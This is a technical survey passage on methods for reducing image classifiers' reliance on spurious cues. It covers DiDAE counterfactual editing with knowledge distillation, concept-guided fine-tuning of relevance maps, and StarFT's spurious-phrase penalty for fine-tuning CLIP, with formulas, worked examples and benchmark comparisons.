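Cutting and pasting can't separate cues that overlap. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, blond hair is more common among women, and no mask can cut apparent gender out of a face. A method called DiDAE therefore edits an image's features and generates a new picture from them. Bender and Morik described it in January 2026 in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, and Bender, Kunz and colleagues extended that work in October 2026 in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*.

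A frozen encoder such as CLIP turns the image into features z. A dictionary supplies directions in feature space, ideally one for each visible property, such as hair colour. If cₖ is the image's value along direction vₖ, changing it to cₖ′ gives

z′ = z + (cₖ′ − cₖ)vₖ.

A diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, then generates an image with features z′. To preserve the pose and layout, the method first finds the noise that would reproduce the original image and starts from that noise.

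The two versions choose the size of the edit differently. Suppose a classifier scores an image as w · z, with a positive score meaning "blond". In the January version, the change along vₖ is

−2(w · z)/(w · vₖ),

which reverses the sign of the score. If the score is 2 and w · vₖ is 0.5, the change is −8 and the new score is −2. But if the classifier hardly uses this direction and w · vₖ is 0.05, the change is −80, which may give features unlike those of any real picture. The October version instead moves cₖ to the lowest or highest value found among validation images.

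A teacher then decides whether the edit changed the true feature. In feature distillation the teacher is the original model, but here it is a person or a separate classifier. Suppose an edit makes a blond woman look like a man but leaves the hair blond, and the classifier's answer changes to "not blond". The true feature, hair color, has not changed, so the method adds the picture to the training set with its old label, "blond". If the hair had turned dark, the method would discard the picture. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set teaches the classifier to ignore the irrelevant change. This procedure is called counterfactual knowledge distillation.

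A person can save time by judging each direction once from a sheet of before-and-after pairs. With 10 directions, 3 classifiers and 100 edited pictures for each combination, this takes 10 decisions instead of 3,000.

Bender and Morik compared DiDAE with four methods that repeatedly adjust an image using gradients. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 trained on CelebA with hair colour and gender correlated in 98% of images. An edit is valid if it changes the predictions of both the classifier and a second network trained to imitate it. Gain is the share of the gap between the original average group accuracy and 100% that the correction closes.

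| Method | Valid edits | Gain | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 20.0% | 18.3% | 0.01 |
| ACE | 26.5% | 19.9% | 0.01 |
| FastDiME | 12.0% | −5.6% | 1.25 |
| SCE | 92.0% | 23.4% | 0.02 |
| DiDAE | 42.0% | 20.4% | 12.04 |

SCE produced valid edits more than twice as often as DiDAE, but its gain was only 3 points higher. Better counterfactuals therefore helped the classifier only slightly here. The difference in cost is much larger. At these speeds, 1,000 pictures take DiDAE about 83 seconds and SCE about 14 hours. (This leaves out training the diffusion model, which a new kind of image may require.)

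The benefit varies by dataset. On synthetic pictures of grey squares, where the background's brightness was the misleading cue, DiDAE raised a ResNet-18's average group accuracy from 51.1% to 91.9%. On CelebA, the corrected ResNet-18 was only 0.8 points ahead of one whose last layer had been retrained on balanced groups.

The comparison with other generators is also unstable. DiME's gain on the grey squares was 0% in January and 69.1% in October. Bender and colleagues still report that DiDAE is up to 2,000 times faster than the best earlier method, with counterfactuals that are at least as good. But the teacher in their main correction tests was a classifier trained on data without the misleading correlation, and someone who had such a classifier could often use it directly.

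The January tests on frozen encoders are closer to the problem of fine-tuning CLIP. Bender and Morik trained a linear classifier for CelebA on CLIP's features. Counterfactual images raised its average group accuracy from 55.0% to 72.3%, while removing the misleading direction from the features raised it to 66.8%. Counterfactual images can therefore correct a classification head, whereas the masked-image method trains the head only on unedited images.

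The October version can also search for an unknown cue. It approximates a classifier with a sparse combination of dictionary directions, edits images along each direction, and counts how often the real classifier changes its answer. An edit is included only if encoding the edited image confirms that the intended property moved in the right direction.

Bender and colleagues applied this to a classifier for freight cars and passenger cars, trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures using features from the DINOv3 encoder. The search found 40 confirmed changes along a direction labelled "tracks". The before-and-after pictures showed that the direction represented a view down a receding railway track, not rails in general. The paper's first author judged it spurious, and one round of correction raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. This is a small gain on an easy task, but the search worked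 without anyone naming a cue in advance.

### Training the relevance map

Elisha and colleagues' concept-guided fine-tuning trains the classifier to have a relevance map that is high on chosen regions and low elsewhere, without changing the images. The map scores each patch from 0 to 1.

The researchers choose the regions by having a language model list visible features of each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird. They then run a segmentation model on 30 images per class and drop any feature it detects in fewer than 15% of those images. This leaves 1,852 features for 500 ImageNet classes.

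Let S be the set of patches that show any of the class's concepts, and let Φₚ be the relevance of patch p. The loss is

L = 0.8(0.5 L_in + 1.2 L_out) + 0.2 L_cls,

where

L_in = −mean of ln Φₚ over patches in S,

L_out = −mean of ln(1 − Φₚ) over patches outside S.

L_cls is the cross-entropy loss with the model's own top prediction as the target, which discourages the new training from disrupting its classifications.

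Suppose a picture has two butterfly patches, with relevance 0.5 and 0.8, and two flower patches, with relevance 0.6 and 0.1. L_in is then 0.46 and L_out is 0.51. If the model gives its prediction a probability of 0.9, the total loss is about 0.69. Lowering the relevance of the first flower patch from 0.6 to 0.2 reduces the total to about 0.36.

Elisha and colleagues fine-tuned four networks already trained to classify ImageNet, using 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes. They used the other 500 classes to test whether the effect carries over to objects whose concepts the networks never trained on. The table gives the average change in accuracy across the four networks, in percentage points.

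| Test set | Classes used in training | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +0.38 | +0.35 |
| ImageNet-V2 | +0.48 | +0.08 |
| ImageNet-R | +4.45 | +2.52 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +2.38 | +0.83 |
| ObjectNet | +6.06 | +6.49 |
| ImageNet-A | +7.31 | +7.98 |

The largest gains, on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, carry over fully to new classes. Editing also helped the masked-image method most on these two datasets. The gain on sketches is small, perhaps because sketches often have little background to suppress.

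These differences are more informative than the absolute scores, which vary between the paper's tables. For example, the ViT-B network scores 54.3% on ObjectNet after the training in the main results, but 42.3% in a follow-up test. The starting networks were also weak under shift. Even after the training, the best of the four reaches only about 33% on ImageNet-A, while zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 scores about 50%, so CLIP may have less to gain from the training.

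Detailed concepts account for little of the improvement in robustness. ViT-B gained 8.0 points on ImageNet-A and 6.6 on ObjectNet with masks of the whole object, compared with 10.0 and 7.2 with concept masks. The difference was clearer on ImageNet itself, where accuracy fell by 1.3 points with whole-object masks and rose by 1.0 with concept masks.

Most of the benefit on ImageNet-A comes from suppressing relevance outside the chosen regions. In a separate test on ImageNet-A, the full loss gained 8.0 points. The gain fell to 3.1 points without L_out, the term that suppresses this outside relevance, but stayed at 8.0 without L_in.

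A map that matches the object more closely does not guarantee a more accurate model. The maps' overlap with the object's outline (mean IoU) rose by 12.5 points for DeiT-III and 5.3 for ViT-B, but ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-A improved more. This is consistent with doubts about how faithfully such maps show what a model uses.

The method also depends on the models that choose the regions. Elisha and colleagues note that the language model's concepts may be imprecise for medical or satellite images and that the segmentation model often misses parts covering less than 2% of a picture.

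### Naming spurious features in text

Kim and colleagues' method, StarFT, uses CLIP's text encoder to specify what the model should not learn. They began by testing FLYP, which fine-tunes with CLIP's image-text loss. After FLYP training on ImageNet, accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 4.4 points for waterbirds on land and by 4.9 points for landbirds on water. It rose slightly for birds on matching backgrounds, as expected if the model relied more on the background.

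StarFT adds a random phrase describing a spurious feature to each class caption, as in "a photo of a tench on the beach". The researchers generated these phrases with a language model, which they first asked what commonly misleads image classifiers. It listed background, texture and resolution.

For each image i, it then computes how the match is divided among the altered captions of all other classes in the batch:

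qᵢ(j) = exp(xᵢ · sⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(xᵢ · sₖ / τ).

Here xᵢ and sⱼ are the image and caption vectors, τ plays the same role as in FLYP's loss, and k runs over captions whose class differs from the image's. The penalty is the KL divergence from the original CLIP's values to the fine-tuned model's. Its weight starts at 0.5 by default and falls steadily during training.

Suppose a photograph of a butterfly has only two such captions, one about a tench on the beach and one about a lemon in the mountains. If the original CLIP splits the match between them 70% to 30% and the fine-tuned model splits it 90% to 10%, the penalty is about 0.15 before weighting, because the fine-tuned model associates the picture more strongly with a caption that is wrong about the object. Captions of the correct class are left out so that the model can still learn to match butterflies with "butterfly", which is useful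 when the original CLIP is poor at the task.

The added words help preserve ID accuracy. On ViT-B/16, a penalty with ordinary captions lowered ImageNet accuracy from FLYP's 82.6% to 80.4%. Adding random words to the captions raised it to 82.3%, and adding background words raised it to 82.7%. Random words did nearly as well as background words, so much of this benefit comes from changing the captions at all, not from naming the right cue.

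The gains on individual test sets don't suggest a benefit specific to backgrounds either. Compared with FLYP, the final version of StarFT gains 6.3 points on ImageNet-R, 5.2 on ImageNet-A and 2.7 on ImageNet-Sketch. Concept-guided fine-tuning, by contrast, helped much less on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-A. StarFT also works on a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, where its OOD accuracy averages 76.1% over the four shifted sets other than ObjectNet, compared with 65.2% for vanilla fine-tuning and 72.0% for the zero-shot model.

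### What each method needs to know

The methods differ in how much someone has to know about the images before training:

| Method | Needed in advance | Models in the main tests | Fine-tuned CLIP on the usual shifted sets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Outlines or boxes for the training objects | ResNet-50, in Roder and Schweighofer's tests | No |
| AutoBackSwap | Rough object labels for a few hundred images, and a background cue to remove | ResNet-50 | No |
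| DiDAE with counterfactual knowledge distillation | A suitable image generator, a dictionary of directions, and a teacher who knows the true feature | ResNet-18, and linear classifiers on frozen encoders | No |
| Concept-guided fine-tuning | A language model and a segmentation model that know the classes | ImageNet classifiers | No |
| StarFT | Words for likely spurious features, which a language model can supply | CLIP ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 | Yes, four of the five |
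| Masked-image method | Class labels only | CLIP ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 | Yes, all five |

AutoBackSwap's gain of 58.8 points on Waterbirds and concept-guided fine-tuning's gain of 8.0 points on ImageNet-A do not show which approach is stronger, because the two benchmarks are very different. Waterbirds without its mismatched images is an extreme case in which one cue predicts every training label, while ImageNet-A contains photographs that a network misclassified for many reasons.

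Naming spurious features gives fine-tuned CLIP no clear advantage on the four usual test sets. With ViT-B/16, StarFT, which names them, averages between 64.4% and 64.6%, as do Morelli and colleagues' L2 penalty and the masked-image method. StarFT helps more clearly on Waterbirds, though its worst-group accuracy there, 40.2%, is far below AutoBackSwap's 92.2%. However, AutoBackSwap was trained on Waterbirds itself, with the background cue known in advance.
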